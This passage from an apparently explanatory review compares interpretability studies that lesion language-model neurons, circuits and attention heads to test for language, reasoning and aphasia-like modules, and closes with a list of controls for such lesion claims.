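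They compared circuits by overlap (intersection over union) and by cross-task faithfulness, which is how faithfully one task's circuit performs another task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The overlap between circuits shows little sign of a language network. Formal circuits share only slightly more edges with each other than with functional circuits. Most of the edges common to all the circuits connect feed-forward blocks, and every circuit includes every feed-forward block. Leaving out the common edges cut the circuits to half their size or less, but median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

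Some of the overlap between the formal and functional circuits might arise because the functional tasks also use language. Hanna and colleagues therefore added two tasks that don't, symbolic arithmetic and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits, only slightly less than the circuits for the other functional tasks had.

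Cross-task faithfulness, the share of performance on one task that another task's circuit recovers, gives a different result. Circuits for one formal task worked better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits performed them best, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The division was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual neurons. But the median faithfulness between formal tasks was only 0.11, so a formal circuit typically recovered about a ninth of the performance on another formal task.

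Nikankin and colleagues found a similar conflict when they compared circuits for text and images. The two circuits shared few components at the question tokens, but the components of one could be swapped for those of the other. In both studies, overlap alone would have suggested a different conclusion.

### The strongest evidence for separate modules

Han and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion from 46 tasks in four domains. Their six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters, several times as many as the models Hanna and colleagues used. They ranked the neurons in the feed-forward blocks by attribution patching and kept the top 0.1% for each task, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

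Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains. Lesions showed the same pattern, reducing accuracy by 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. Models that lost neurons for language could still reason but made grammatical errors, while models that lost neurons for physical reasoning wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

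The design rules out several problems that affect other lesion studies. Han and colleagues never tested a lesion on the task they had used to choose the neurons, so removing neurons that mattered only for one set of prompts would have had little effect. Lesions from other domains are also a better control than random ones, because they remove neurons that are important for something. If the selected neurons had been outliers necessary for every task, removing them would have lowered accuracy in all four domains.

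Han and colleagues also varied the replacement value in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped after they removed neurons for language or for formal reasoning.

| Neurons removed | Replacement value | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Counterfactual | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| Language | Mean | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Language | Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 |
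| Formal reasoning | Counterfactual | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| Formal reasoning | Mean | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | Zero | 6.2 | 0.7 |

The lesions are selective with all three replacement values, but counterfactual values do two to five times as much damage within a domain as the other two. The headline loss of 25.9% therefore measures how much accuracy a model loses when these neurons carry wrong information, and overstates how much it would lose if they carried none.

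The result also depends on how many neurons are kept. When Han and colleagues kept the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains. The ratio fell to 4.3 at 0.1%, 2.1 at 1% and 1.4 at 5%, so specialisation is evidently concentrated in the few neurons with the largest effects. This may partly explain why Hanna and colleagues found so little separation by overlap, since their circuits had to be large enough to recover most of a model's performance. Their neuron circuits made up a larger share of the model than their edge circuits did, and overlap between them was low for almost all tasks.

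The choice of tasks may explain some of the remaining difference. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these". Eight of their 20 formal tasks are four kinds of calculation, each written once in symbols and once in words. Such similar tasks should share many neurons even in a model without broader modules. In Hanna and colleagues' study, the tasks of naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, about four times the median. Recalculating the averages without near-duplicate tasks would show how much of the 12.9% depends on them.

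Tasks in the same domain also tend to have similar prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, with two worked examples followed by a new case. Han and colleagues' control with GPT-2 supports the idea that overlap in neurons reflects more than similarity in the prompts' meaning, but a shared layout could still contribute. Three of the social tasks also give two worked examples, so comparing them with the physical tasks would help to measure the layout's effect.

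The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where localisers had also failed. Removing neurons for social tasks did more damage to other social tasks than to the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

All 46 tasks are text, so the study doesn't directly test whether images and text use separate neurons. The neurons for physical reasoning might also be used for questions about photographs, or a vision-language model might develop others. Repeating the study with pictures would also require changing the method, because Han and colleagues scored each neuron only at the last token of the prompt. In a question about a picture, that token is normally text, so the method would miss neurons that are active only at the image tokens.

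### Comparisons with aphasia and brain scans

Some researchers judge a lesion by whether the damaged model behaves like a person with brain damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and compares their answers with transcripts of people with and without aphasia. Human experts judged that earlier lesion methods had mostly produced machine errors, such as loops and stray brackets, instead of anything like aphasic speech.

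The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, three groups of aphasia and machine errors. It correctly classified 83.3% of held-out transcripts. They then searched for attention heads to zero, adding heads until the classifier gave the target type of aphasia a probability above 0.5. This worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, compared with 10 for the best method that searched without the classifier.

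The comparison is biased towards the new method because the same classifier guided the search and judged the result, although experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels. The sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped considerably, and the effects of the lesions did not carry over reliably to other tasks. The search shows that removing heads can make a model's answer sound aphasic, but it is weaker evidence that those heads have the same role as the brain regions whose damage causes aphasia.

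Researchers disagree about how closely the errors of damaged models resemble those of people with aphasia. The paper cites work by Roll and colleagues, who concluded that they do not. Yang, Guan and colleagues had matched most of their stroke patients' picture-naming errors. In their model, damage to early layers mostly stopped it from answering, damage to middle layers produced words with related meanings, and damage to late layers produced invented words. The depth of the damage seems to have mattered more than whether it hit the units selected by a localiser.

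In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used six multilingual models to predict brain activity in scans of 112 healthy native speakers of English, Chinese or French who were listening to *The Little Prince*. Zeroing 1% of the weights that mattered in all three languages lowered the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60%, which the researchers interpret as evidence of a shared core for language.

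The lesion may simply have broken the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Giving every token the same probability would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model predicted text far worse than random guessing. Almost any use of its vectors would therefore give worse results. Lesioning weights important for a single language was more informative, because the models still worked and the predictions worsened mainly for speakers of that language.

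### Controls for a lesion claim

Five controls would have caught most of these problems:

- Random sets should match the selected units in layer and typical activation as well as in number. A random set that happens to miss a model's few outlier units will look harmless beside a set that includes them, whatever the selected units encode.
- The lesion should harm one task and spare another of similar difficulty, and ideally a second lesion should do the reverse. Lu and colleagues' critical neurons passed a comparison with random sets, but a single text prompt was enough to show that they were not specific to images.
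- Researchers should select units on one set of inputs and measure their effect on another. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the neurons most selective for a concept separated it from other concepts by about 6 standard deviations on the data used to choose them, but by only about 2 on new data. Testing on a different task, as Han and colleagues did, is stricter still.
- The result should hold under more than one ranking and more than one replacement value. The English lesions failed in most models under one ranking and succeeded in most under another. Replacing a unit's value with its mean as well as with zero would reveal damage that comes only from an unusually large shift.
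- In a multimodal model, researchers should repeat the lesion at image tokens alone, at audio tokens alone and at text tokens alone. Removing Qwen3-VL's dual-use experts everywhere made them look essential to vision, but nearly all the damage came from the text tokens.
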